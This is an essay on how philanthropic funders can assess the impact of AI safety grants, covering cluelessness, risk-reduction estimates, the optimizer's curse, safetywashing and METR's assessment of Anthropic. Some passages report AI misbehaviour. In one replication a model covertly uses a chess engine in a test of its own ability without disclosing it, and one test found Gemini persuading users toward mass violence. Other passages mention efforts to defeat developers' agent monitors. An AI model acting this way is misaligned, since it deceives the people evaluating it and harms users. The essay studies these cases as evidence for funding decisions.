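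Results are hardest to measure for technical research on future systems. Redwood Research can test its control procedures on today's models, but nobody will know whether they work against a much more capable model until somebody builds one. A model evaluation, by contrast, can produce a score within days. Policy groups usually find out within a few years whether a bill has passed, but they may never find out whether it prevented any harm.

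### The systems keep changing

The ARC Prize Foundation launched a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Humans could solve all of its environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A funder who had used the test in spring to set a three-year goal would have needed a new goal within eight months.

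The perfect score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. So the choice of setup changed the score by almost 30 points, which is more than many grants could be expected to change it.

Researchers call a benchmark, or standard test, *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. If two models solve all 40 exercises in Cybench, one may be at the limit of its ability while the other may be capable of breaking into far better defended networks. Berger and Oehlsen note that progress regularly makes benchmarks obsolete. Someone must then pay for a harder test, and its scores aren't comparable with scores on the old one.

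Forecasters haven't been good at predicting how fast AI improves. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and specialists had given it 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in carbon removal. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. This slow progress is bad for the climate, but it lets funders keep the same targets.

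Rapid change can also hide a success. If a research grant halves the number of harmful errors AI agents make per million tasks, but people give agents ten times as many tasks, the total number of errors still rises fivefold. A funder who looked only at the total would conclude that the work had failed, even though errors would have risen tenfold without the grant.

This obstacle affects model evaluations most, because their value depends on telling current models apart. Research findings also go out of date, because a safeguard that works on one model may fail on its successor. Laws can too, if they define a dangerous model by a fixed score or amount of computing power.

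### The work might do harm

The obstacles so far make it hard to say how much good a grant did. For some AI work it is also hard to say whether the grant did good at all. Muehlhauser called this *sign uncertainty* in his 2020 essay and gave two examples:

- Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe. It might also increase the risk, by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.
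- Faster AI development might improve the odds of a good outcome, because economic growth makes politics less of a fight over fixed resources. It might also leave too little time to develop safeguards.

Muehlhauser used an example to show why the risk of harm matters more than the risk of ordinary failure. A $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. If the grant instead has a 40% chance of the same benefit, a 20% chance of 100 units of harm and a 40% chance of no effect, its expected value falls to 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000. If the chance of harm were 40%, the expected value would be zero. A funder who accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes can accept the first grant much more easily than the second.

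Muehlhauser had encountered this problem more often in governance than in technical alignment research, but it occurs in technical work too. A method that makes models follow instructions more reliably may also make them more profitable and speed up their release. A test of dangerous abilities may show an attacker what to aim for.

Funders do sometimes become more confident about whether an intervention helps or harms. Berger and Oehlsen's later essay presents Muehlhauser's questions as a description of the early days. They now value proposals to require safety practices of large developers, such as California's SB 53. They point to faster AI progress, wider agreement about the worst risks, and experiments in which models misbehaved. Those are good reasons to take the risks more seriously, but they don't show whether regulation would give less careful countries an advantage, which was Muehlhauser's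 question.

#### Two investments in AI companies

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that mostly worked on advancing AI. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that it made the grant mainly for the partnership, in particular the chance to influence how OpenAI approached safety. OpenAI had emphasised distributing AI broadly, and Open Philanthropy thought this might either reduce the risks from AI or increase them.

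OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, and governments have since made AI competitiveness a priority. A critic can argue that the grant helped start a race. A defender can reply that the $30 million probably changed little, since the grant page states that OpenAI had other large sources of money, while a director who cared about safety may have changed a good deal. Settling this would require answering two counterfactual questions, how fast OpenAI would have grown without the grant and what its board would have decided without Karnofsky, as well as one of Muehlhauser's questions, whether faster progress was bad.

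Open Philanthropy planned to ask at renewal whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force" for reducing risk. This was the right question, but answering it required judgement, and the people best placed to judge had close ties to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed on the same page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

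Amodei later left to co-found Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first big funding round, worth $124 million. This was an investment, not a grant, but Tallinn had the same doubt about it. In a 2023 interview for Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he welcomed a company focused on safety but added that "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed up development. He considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the AI companies he had seen, but was not sure that anyone should be doing such work.

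Tallinn's strategy had been to "displace money that doesn't care", and by 2023 he thought it had failed. The strategy makes it harder to tell whether his investment in Anthropic did more good than harm, because displacing other investors' money reduces both. If others would have funded Anthropic anyway, his money did little to speed up the race or to create a safer company. The remaining effect would be whatever influence he gained as an investor, some of which he used to argue for a board seat for Muehlhauser.

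Whether the early investment looks good in 20 years will depend partly on what Anthropic's founders and staff do with the shares they have pledged to charity.

### Cluelessness

Philosophers discuss a more general version of this problem. *Cluelessness*, a 2016 paper by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, asks whether anyone can know which of two actions has better consequences overall, including those in the distant future.

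Her first case is helping an old woman across a road. This changes other people's journeys by a few seconds, which can change which child a couple conceives that day, and so everything that child and its descendants do. These effects will almost certainly matter more than the help did. There is no reason to expect them to fade with time, and they will not fully cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to be good or bad, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number, so 10,000 effects add up to about ten times as much as 100.

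Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it is harmless. Helping the woman might lead to the birth of a dictator, but refusing to help might do so through an exactly parallel chain of events. We should give the two possibilities equal probability, so they cancel out in the expected value and leave only the foreseeable effects.

The philosopher James Lenman rejects that step because it relies on a *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, the chance that it is red is one half when the options are "red" and "not red", but much smaller when you list every colour. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unlimited version of the principle. Everyone relies on some version of it for coin tosses, and statisticians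 rely on one to analyse medical trials. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later discussion note, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

*Complex cluelessness* arises when there are reasons to expect one action to have systematically better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Assessors count the children's lives saved, but saving children also affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so they don't cancel out.

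Muehlhauser asks whether regulation would make AI developers more careful or help careless countries. The first argument is about how companies behave, and the second is about competition between states. Both are plausible, but that doesn't mean each has a 50% probability.

#### What can a clueless donor do?

One reply is that a rational person settles on a probability. Suppose regulation will do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. A donor who puts the chance of good at 55% calculates an expected value of +10 and supports it, while a donor who puts it at 45% calculates −10 and opposes it. Greaves allows that this reply may be correct. It gives each donor an answer, but two reasonable donors with the same evidence can still fund opposite campaigns.

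Another approach lets the donor hold a range of probabilities when the evidence doesn't support a single one. With a range of 45% to 55%, the expected value runs from −10 to +10. What the donor may do depends on the rule. A liberal rule permits an action unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so both supporting and not supporting regulation are permissible. A restrictive rule forbids an action if an alternative is better at any probability in the range, so both are forbidden. Greaves finds a third rule most promising because it best fits the discomfort people feel in such cases. Under that rule, it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible, and the donor gets no more guidance than from the other two.

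Greaves ends by raising a doubt about her own problem, which is that choosing a job, having children or going to war can all meet her conditions for complex cluelessness, yet most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. Perhaps donors should do the same. This would not reassure me much as a funder, because I might not find out that a grant was a mistake, as people usually do when they choose the wrong job.

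A newer reply is to leave out the effects one is clueless about. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) calls this *bracketing* and develops two versions, and *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) explains how they differ. The bottom-up version considers each person a choice might affect, sets aside those for whom it is indeterminate which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. The top-down version looks for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison as a whole has a clear answer. Under either version, a donor might buy bednets for the sake of the children they protect and set aside the unknown effects on later generations.

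The main objection is that bracketing can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Someone with such preferences might pay for each swap and end up with the original option and less money. In response, Kollin and colleagues extend bracketing to a series of choices in a way that avoids this problem. The bottom-up version of bracketing can also favour an option that is worse than another however the uncertain facts turn out.

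Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to improve the far future. The implication for AI safety is less clear. An AI catastrophe would kill people alive now, so a donor can care about it without being a longtermist. But if regulation might raise or lower the danger to those people, a donor who uses bracketing would set them aside too.

The debate is still open. Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, offered $7,000 in prizes for essays and comments on a related argument, and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional entry, such as an original solution. A donor can't avoid the problem by keeping the money, because not funding something also has unknown effects.

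### Which obstacles could better data reduce?

Better data could reduce parts of every obstacle, but some parts would remain however much a funder spent on collecting it.

| Obstacle | What better data could settle | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| No common unit | Some disagreements about how likely each harm is | How to weigh deaths, money, freedom and future generations |
| Success is a non-event | How often models fail in tests, and how often small accidents occur | Whether a rare catastrophe has become rarer |
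| Shared credit | Who did what, and when | How to divide a result that needed several contributors |
| Late results | Which early signs predict later success | The need to choose grants before the final result |
| Changing systems | How current models behave | How models that nobody has built will behave |
| Unknown sign | Particular effects, such as whether a law drives developers abroad | How to weigh effects that point in opposite directions |

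Data could narrow some disputes, such as whether language models help people make biological weapons. Coefficient Giving supported the groups behind two papers on this question. One found that models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, from RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially increase the risk of an attack. Berger and Oehlsen point out that the papers examined somewhat different conditions. A larger study could give the same tasks to people with and without a model and vary those conditions one at a time. Researchers would have to repeat it as models improved, but funders would learn something from each round.

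No similar study could show whether a donor's whole portfolio had made a catastrophe less likely. That would require many comparable worlds and agreement on how much each harm matters. A funder can only estimate the change in risk from the available evidence, and the estimate will depend heavily on who makes it.

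## Can funders estimate the reduction in risk instead?

Funders who want a number anyway usually split the question into parts and guess each one:

risk reduction = baseline risk × share of it the work addresses × relative reduction if the work succeeds × chance of success × share due to the grant

Take an invented $10 million grant to a group that is developing a way to detect when an AI agent deceives its users. The donor makes these guesses:

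- There is a 5% chance this century of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.
- Deceptive agents account for 20% of that risk.
- A working detector would remove 1% of their share.
- The group has a 30% chance of producing one.
- The grant deserves 30% of the credit, because other donors would have paid for some of the work and developers will have to build the detector into their products.

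The grant then lowers the risk by 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.01 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.000009, or nine in a million, from 5% to 4.9991%. Since the catastrophe would kill about 800 million people, the grant prevents 7,200 expected deaths at about $1,400 each.

Nobody has measured any of the five inputs to this estimate, though it looks like a figure a malaria charity might publish. With Roman Yampolskiy's 99% as the baseline, the same grant would reduce risk by an estimated 178 in a million, and with Yann LeCun's estimate of effectively zero, it would reduce risk by almost nothing. The last input is hard even to define when several contributors share the credit.

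### How far off could the answer be?

Suppose the donor is 90% sure that each guess is within a factor of three of the truth, so the baseline is probably between 1.7% and 15%. If all five guesses were three times too high, the answer would be 243 times too high. That is unlikely if the errors are independent, because some will be too high and others too low. On a logarithmic scale, the combined error then grows with the square root of the number of guesses, so the 90% range for the product extends a factor of 3^√5, or about twelve, above and below the estimate. This gives a 90% range of 0.8 to 105 in a million for the grant's reduction in risk.

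If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the mean is about 27 in a million, three times the central estimate, and the highest 5% of possible values account for 44% of that mean. A donor who goes by expected value is therefore paying largely for the unlikely cases in which several guesses were much too low.

The errors are probably also correlated. Someone who is too optimistic about a research method may overestimate both its chance of success and the good it would do. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the range would widen from a factor of 12 to about 70.

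The formula also leaves out the possibility that the funded work increases the risk, because the product of five positive numbers is always positive. A successful detector might, for example, make developers overconfident. If there were a 30% chance that it would increase the risk by as much as the donor hoped to reduce it, the expected reduction would fall from 9 to 3.6 in a million.

A wide range matters less if every value in it leads to the same decision. The economist Charles Jones points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger comes within two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year on it could make sense, depending on how well the spending works. The invented grant would meet this standard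 even if the estimate were 7,000 times too high. But nearly any grant that did some good would also meet it, so the standard is little help to a donor dividing $10 million among 50 applicants.

### Two to five times as cost-effective

Coefficient Giving says it can typically offer outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. Because this is a ratio, Coefficient Giving doesn't need to know the baseline risk to make the claim. Its appeal makes the claim twice, once without qualification and once as something "we believe", but gives no calculation. I read it as the professional judgement of an adviser who knows the grants well and is also looking for donors.

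One of its reasons, matching, can be partly quantified. Many of its top grantees want no single funder to supply most of their money, so $1 from an outside donor can let Good Ventures give about $1 more. Suppose $1 to such a grantee does *k* units of good, and $1 to Good Ventures' marginal grant does 1 unit. The outside dollar adds *k* units, and the Good Ventures dollar adds *k* − 1, because it would otherwise have done 1 unit elsewhere. The total gain is 2*k* − 1. To reach a factor of two, the grantee must be 1.5 times as cost-effective as the marginal grant, and to reach five it must be three times as cost-effective. If it is only as cost-effective as the marginal grant, the match adds nothing. Matching can therefore explain part of the gap, but only if the grantees are considerably more cost-effective than the marginal grant.

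The marginal grant has probably changed too. Coefficient Giving made the claim in October 2025 and now expects to commit nearly three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. If it funds the best work first, its last dollar now does less good, and the ratio could rise even if what it offers outside donors is no better. But new opportunities may have appeared as quickly as its funding grew.

### Rankings without risk figures

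Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs, has tried to compare grants without estimating the absolute risk. It believes one organisation could save ten times as many future lives per dollar as another, but finds such effects hard to quantify. Its *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities* describes a system modelled on chess ratings. Chess players gain points by winning, and gain more by beating a stronger opponent. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. For grants, an assessor's opinion about which of two is better replaces the result of a game. This can produce a consistent ranking from many small judgements. But if the assessors share a mistaken view of what reduces risk, no later result will lower the ratings of the grants they favoured, as losing a game would lower a chess player's rating.

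Climate researchers at Founders Pledge developed a method closer to the formula. *How We Think about Expected Impact in Climate Philanthropy* (Ackva, Phelan and colleagues, 2023) breaks a grant down into questions such as what it acts on, where, who does the work, and how much the funding adds. The answers serve as *impact multipliers*. A grant that looks three times as good as another on one question and half as good on the next is rated 1.5 times as good overall. Founders Pledge has since used multipliers in its work on global catastrophic risks.

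Founders Pledge's public case for particular AI grants contains no estimate of risk reduction. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth $1.16 million in total. The largest, $500,000, went to the research group FAR.AI for model evaluations that measure manipulation. An earlier FAR.AI test had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, which is good evidence that FAR.AI's work can change what a developer does. Founders Pledge also gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work to defend the UK's AI safety institutions, arguing that defending them costs far less than rebuilding them. Both arguments are sensible, but neither is a reason to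 make one grant five times as large as the other.

### Putting AI and malaria on one scale

In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a model that gives numerical comparisons of work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. The user enters a range for each input, and the model draws 150,000 random combinations of values from those ranges. In many of them, a project to reduce existential risk makes no difference. In some, it prevents human extinction and our descendants settle other star systems. In others, it causes human extinction.

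Rethink Priorities found that the value of such projects depended mostly on how long humanity's successors survive and how fast they spread through space. Neither input measures the quality of a particular AI project. When the model allowed for a long future, the expected value switched between positive and negative from one run to the next and stabilized only after billions of draws. The model treated the inputs as independent, but Rethink Priorities warned that if projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity spreads quickly, their expected value might be "massively negative".

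Rethink Priorities now uses a newer model to allocate donations through its Cross-Cause Fund, launched in May. The fund pools donations and divides them among eight other funds, including Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund. Its first round distributed more than $700,000 (Rethink Priorities, 2026).

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how much scores depend on the treatment of very good outcomes. The scores below are for a donor who cares only about humans, including those in the far future. In the middle column, every outcome has full weight. In the right-hand column, the weight falls rapidly for outcomes above the 97.5th percentile, to 1% of full weight at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th.

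| Fund | Every outcome at full weight | Best outcomes discounted |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety (Longview) | 1.1 × 10³⁰ | −2.7 × 10³¹ |
| Biosecurity (Sentinel Bio) | 1.1 × 10³¹ | −5.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Global health (GiveWell) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

With the discount, the AI fund's estimated effect changes from an astronomical benefit to a harm about 25 times as large. The discount reduces the weight of the best outcomes and leaves the worst at full weight, so it is bound to favour funds with little chance of backfiring. The result therefore isn't evidence that AI safety grants do harm. But it does show that whether the estimate is positive or negative depends on the best 2.5% of the simulated outcomes, about which nobody has any data.

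How a donor combines the two views matters just as much. Suppose the donor has $10 million and is 80% convinced by the sceptical column and 20% by the other. If the donor splits the money in those proportions, $8 million goes to GiveWell and $2 million to biosecurity. If the donor instead averages the scores with those weights, biosecurity gets everything, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still vastly more than 20,000.

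Some of the fund's inputs also appear in the simple formula. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* lists the division of extinction risk among AI, biological and nuclear causes as a major uncertainty, and warns that small changes in the shares can move significant portions of the money. The effect of particular projects on those risks is also uncertain.

### Why calculate at all?

The best argument for these models is that people who refuse to use one still make the same guesses in their heads. Rethink Priorities sees little reason to think those unstated models do better. Its *Frequently asked questions* gives the example of a 1% and a 0.001% chance of success, both of which a person might call "unlikely", though the first is a thousand times the second.

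Writing the guesses down also makes disagreements easier to resolve. Two grantmakers who argue about the deception detector may find that they agree on everything except its chance of success, which one puts at 30% and the other at 3%. They can then ask a specialist about the detector's chances instead of arguing about whether AI is dangerous.

A model can also show which guesses don't matter. Rethink Priorities reduced the estimated cost-effectiveness of causes other than AI by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI makes their work irrelevant. A staff member told a reader that the figure was an approximation, chosen after informally asking several people. But raising the discount to 90% would not move much more money to AI. The division of extinction risk deserves far more research than the discount, a conclusion that would have been hard to reach by intuition.

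Rethink Priorities also argues that explicit models make it harder to fudge the numbers. I think this is right when the inputs are published, because critics can change them and rerun the model. The argument is less convincing when a grantmaker does the calculation privately. Raising each of the five inputs by 60%, which might seem reasonable for any one of them, makes the answer about ten times as large.

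Another danger is false precision. The Cross-Cause Fund's published split looks exact because a fund has to allocate every dollar. Rethink Priorities asks readers to treat it as "our best current answer under uncertainty, not as a measurement", and has not yet published a full analysis of how the split changes with different inputs. Errors can be large even when results are easier to measure. Founders Pledge warned that its estimates of how much money some charities raise for others could easily be off by a factor of two to three, even though those charities can count donations.

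### The optimizer's curse

An adviser who chooses the grant with the highest estimate will tend to overestimate its value, even if each estimate is fair on its own. Suppose an adviser considers 20 grants that, unknown to the adviser, are all exactly as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant. Each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the truth. Because the grants are equally good, the highest estimate is the one with the largest upward error, and it will typically be about 3.4 times too high.

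The option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, a problem decision analysts call the *optimizer's curse*. The overestimate grows with more options and vaguer estimates. If the errors were as large as the factor of twelve for the detector grant, the top estimate would typically be about 15 times too high.

A factor of 3.4 is within Coefficient Giving's range of two to five, so selection alone could produce a figure of that size. This doesn't refute the claim, because Coefficient Giving has real reasons to expect outside money to go further. But without a calculation, outsiders can't tell whether it corrected for selection.

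The standard correction is to move each estimate towards the value of a typical grant, and to move vague estimates further. If grants really differ by about a factor of three either way, and the errors in the estimates are equally large, then a grant that looks four times as good as a typical one is probably about twice as good. If the errors are a factor of twelve, it is probably only about 1.3 times as good. It is hard to know how much AI safety grants really differ, so funders still have to rely on judgement.

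Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* applies similar reasoning to time, arguing that estimates of more distant effects should count for less because they are more uncertain. After launching the Cross-Cause Fund, its staff said they might add such a correction for catastrophic-risk grants, but had no good sense of how large it should be for effects more than 500 years away. For now the model uses the sceptical profiles, which reduce the influence of extreme results without estimating how wrong they are.

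### Comparisons in which the guesses cancel

Suppose a second group applies to the donor for $10 million, also to work on detecting deceptive agents. The baseline risk and the share due to such agents are the same for both applicants. When the donor divides one group's estimated risk reduction by the other's, those two inputs cancel, however wrong they are. Two people who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 99% can therefore agree about which group to fund.

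The table shows how much this helps if, as before, each input is uncertain by a factor of three and the errors are independent. The last column applies when one grant's estimate is three times the other's and the donor had no earlier reason to prefer either.

| What the two grants have in common | 90% range for the ratio, either way | Chance that the higher-rated grant is better |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Factor of 32 | 70% |
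| Baseline risk and share of it addressed | Factor of 15 | 75% |
| Also the relative reduction from success | Factor of 9 | 79% |
| Everything except the chance of success | Factor of 5 | 88% |

Cancelling the baseline still leaves three uncertain inputs for each grant, which limits its usefulness. The comparison is fairly reliable only when the grants are close substitutes, such as grants to two teams working on the same method. Cancelling the baseline helps less when comparing a research project with a campaign for a law, and it may not help at all when comparing AI safety with biosecurity.

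A funder choosing between similar projects can investigate the factors that differ between them without estimating the chance of catastrophe. It can find out whether a team finished its earlier projects, whether other researchers could reproduce the results, and whether another donor has already offered to pay.

The ranking is correct only if the work is beneficial. If a detector mainly encouraged developers to release dangerous models sooner, the group more likely to build one would do more harm, and the donor would have ranked the applicants in the wrong order.

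## What can be measured in research, model testing and training programmes?

A funder can compare research teams by their past work before making a grant, and can keep measuring their results afterwards. It can count citations of a team's papers, government bodies that run a test, or graduates of a course who find jobs. These measures are all proxies and are subject to *Goodhart's law*: a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for raising it. They differ considerably in how easily a grantee can raise them without doing anything useful, and in how much a funder could improve them at modest cost.

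### Research

Coefficient Giving's public case for the data publisher Epoch AI relies on praise from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, an award from a New York Times columnist, and citations by newspapers, the British government and the 2025 International AI Safety Report. This is good evidence that people read Epoch's work. But the work can lower risk only if it changes some readers' decisions, and a citation doesn't show whether it did.

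Citation counts also rise as the field grows. If the number of AI safety papers doubles every year, a mediocre paper from 2026 may collect more citations in its first year than an excellent one from 2023 did. Comparing each paper with others on the same topic from the same month removes most of that effect. But authors can still cite their friends, or choose to write surveys, which attract more citations than reports of failed experiments do.

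A funder learns more from finding people who use the work than from a mention in a newspaper. Epoch, for example, publishes an index that combines many test scores into one measure of a model's ability. Anthropic built its own version of the index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the model-testing group METR used Anthropic's version to estimate how fast the company's models are improving. Both organisations therefore relied on Epoch's method for a measurement that mattered to them.

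Funders tend to want adoption by AI companies more than any other use of the research they fund. Companies, however, readily adopt research that makes their products better, whether or not it makes them safer. Adoption is stronger evidence when the company has to accept a drawback, such as greater use of computing power, slower answers or a later release. A funder can also ask whether an adopted safeguard works. METR, for example, has tried to defeat the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal AI agents. Adoption outside the companies is useful evidence too, because the adopter has less commercial motive. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, now does the kind of AI control research that Redwood pioneered.

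Expert reviewers can judge things that counts don't measure, such as whether a result is surprising or whether a method could work on stronger models. But in a small field, reviewers often know the authors and may have trained with them. A funder can reduce this problem by removing the names and mixing in papers it didn't fund. It can then also see whether reviewers rate the funded papers any higher than the others.

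Replication is harder to fake, and with AI models it can be cheap. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model plays chess. The prompt describes the game as a test of the model's own ability, but a strong chess program is available on the same computer. Astra used the program in all 20 games, as in the original experiment, and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself. Astra read the file and used the program in none of five games. So the original finding held up, but it may have been partly a finding about an ambiguous instruction. (Five games are few. A model that cheated 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of playing five honest ones.)

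A funder could routinely pay for such checks. Suppose it has supported 40 papers and pays independent teams to repeat the work in ten of them, chosen at random after publication. If the results of seven hold up, those of between 16 and 36 of the 40 probably would. That range is wide, but it is based on evidence rather than opinions about the researchers. Random selection also gives researchers a reason to work carefully on every paper, because they don't know in advance which ones will be checked.

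#### Safetywashing

Many safety researchers report progress as a higher score on a benchmark. Richard Ren and colleagues examined this practice in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. For each of dozens of models, they combined scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of general capability, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed it. Many followed it closely, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Models did better on TruthfulQA largely because they were becoming more capable in general. Scores on other benchmarks, including some for social bias, did not rise with capability in this way.

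*Safetywashing* is the paper's term for presenting such general improvement as progress in safety, which can happen without dishonesty. A grantee might report that its method raised a model's safety score from 60 to 75. If models of the same general ability typically score 72 without the method, it accounts for at most three points of the gain. The funder can see this only if the grantee reports the comparison.

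The 2024 study covered models that are now several generations old, and many of its benchmarks were sets of questions. Researchers now also test what AI agents do when given tools and a task. General capability can affect those scores too, and its effect is harder to correct for, as the cheating tests below show.

### Who uses a model evaluation?

The best evidence that Cybench, the test of hacking ability that Coefficient Giving supported, is useful is that governments chose to use it. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, an early-2025 call for better tests, records that British and American government institutes ran Cybench on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The institutes also ran LAB-Bench, a biology test with the same funder.

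According to the same document, Cybench measures a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability and doesn't directly test whether a model can find the previously unknown flaws that elite attackers exploit. A low score is therefore mildly reassuring, but a high score doesn't establish that the model is dangerous. Open Philanthropy wanted tests that could provide evidence of danger as well as reassurance. It asked for tasks that take world-class experts days, a link to a specific route to catastrophe, and *construct validity*, meaning that high scores correspond to high real-world ability and low scores to low ability.

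Counting the institutes that use a test would reward qualities other than validity, because institutes more readily run tests that are cheap, quick to score and compatible with their software. Open Philanthropy required validity and treated compatibility as a bonus, which seems right. A grantee whose renewal depends on how many institutes run its test has reason to prioritise compatibility over validity.

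Cybench's theory of change next requires a test result to alter a decision. Developers released both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but the tests may still have been useful, because a test that correctly finds a model safe enough should lead to its release. If a test has a 5% chance of changing the decision about any one model, there is still a 60% chance that it will have changed nothing after ten models, though it may have been well worth the money.

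Funders still don't know what the developer would have done if the score had been higher. They can learn this from an if-then policy, provided the developer names the triggering score before the test. Funders could then count the tests tied to such a commitment, and later count how often a developer's model reached the score and the developer did what it had promised. Few grantees could inflate the second count by themselves.

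### Did METR change Anthropic's mind?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the threshold can be met if Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as the earlier pace would have produced in two, provided automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain.

METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to find out how fast Anthropic's models were improving. They spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment. On November 5, 2026, they reported that the models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

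A donor to METR could put those two events in one sentence and claim a success. The longer sequence makes the claim less obvious.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | METR objects to the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report |
| August | Anthropic tells the public that AI has not yet doubled the pace of its research |
| August 12 | METR starts work at Anthropic |
| October 26 | Anthropic warns in its stock-market prospectus that it may notice an acceleration only afterwards |
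| October 29 | METR finishes work at Anthropic |
| November 2 | Anthropic amends the prospectus: it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR publishes its assessment |
| November 10 | Anthropic amends the prospectus again: it has met the threshold |

METR's findings could have influenced the wording of November 2, although their publication can't have. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. Anthropic's staff must therefore have seen the findings before they were published, and they had been answering METR's questions since August.

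The five-day gap is in any case weak evidence that METR's assessment was decisive. Anthropic was filing a new version of its prospectus about once a week, so any change of view in early November would have appeared soon after the assessment, whatever its cause. If the chance of so short a gap was 90% if METR was decisive and 60% if it wasn't, someone who began by thinking it 50% likely that METR was decisive should raise that probability to 60%.

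There are good reasons to think Anthropic would have made the same decision anyway. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report already called an acceleration of more than a factor of two plausible. Anthropic's published estimates were also high. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites one of at least 1.5 from about six weeks earlier and another of about 1.7. Lawyers for a company that is about to sell shares also want it to disclose such things. Finally, Anthropic attributed its decision to the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, whereas METR's main estimate concerned past progress.

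The best evidence on the other side is the content of METR's criticism. In its May review, METR (2026) complained that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration, and that the staff survey behind Anthropic's argument provided little evidence about the level of risk. By August Anthropic was comparing the acceleration with a factor of two. METR then calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned against that view. Anthropic's staff would have found such specific points hard to ignore. The points make it likely that METR influenced the discussion, but not that it determined the result.

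Dated drafts would help to show how much METR influenced Anthropic's determination. Its effect was probably small if Anthropic's staff drafted the determination before they received METR's findings, and probably large if an early draft concluded that the company was below the threshold and a later one reversed that conclusion, citing METR's calculation. Separate interviews with the people who made the decision would provide further evidence, though they might give too much credit to an evaluator they hope to work with again. It would also help to know how other developers with similar technology but no METR team on site described their progress that autumn.

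A sealed forecast would have been better still. In August, somebody could have asked the responsible staff at Anthropic when they expected to meet the threshold. If most had said November, METR could claim little credit for the timing. Collecting such forecasts at the start of the next assessment would cost almost nothing, and a funder could make it a condition of the grant.

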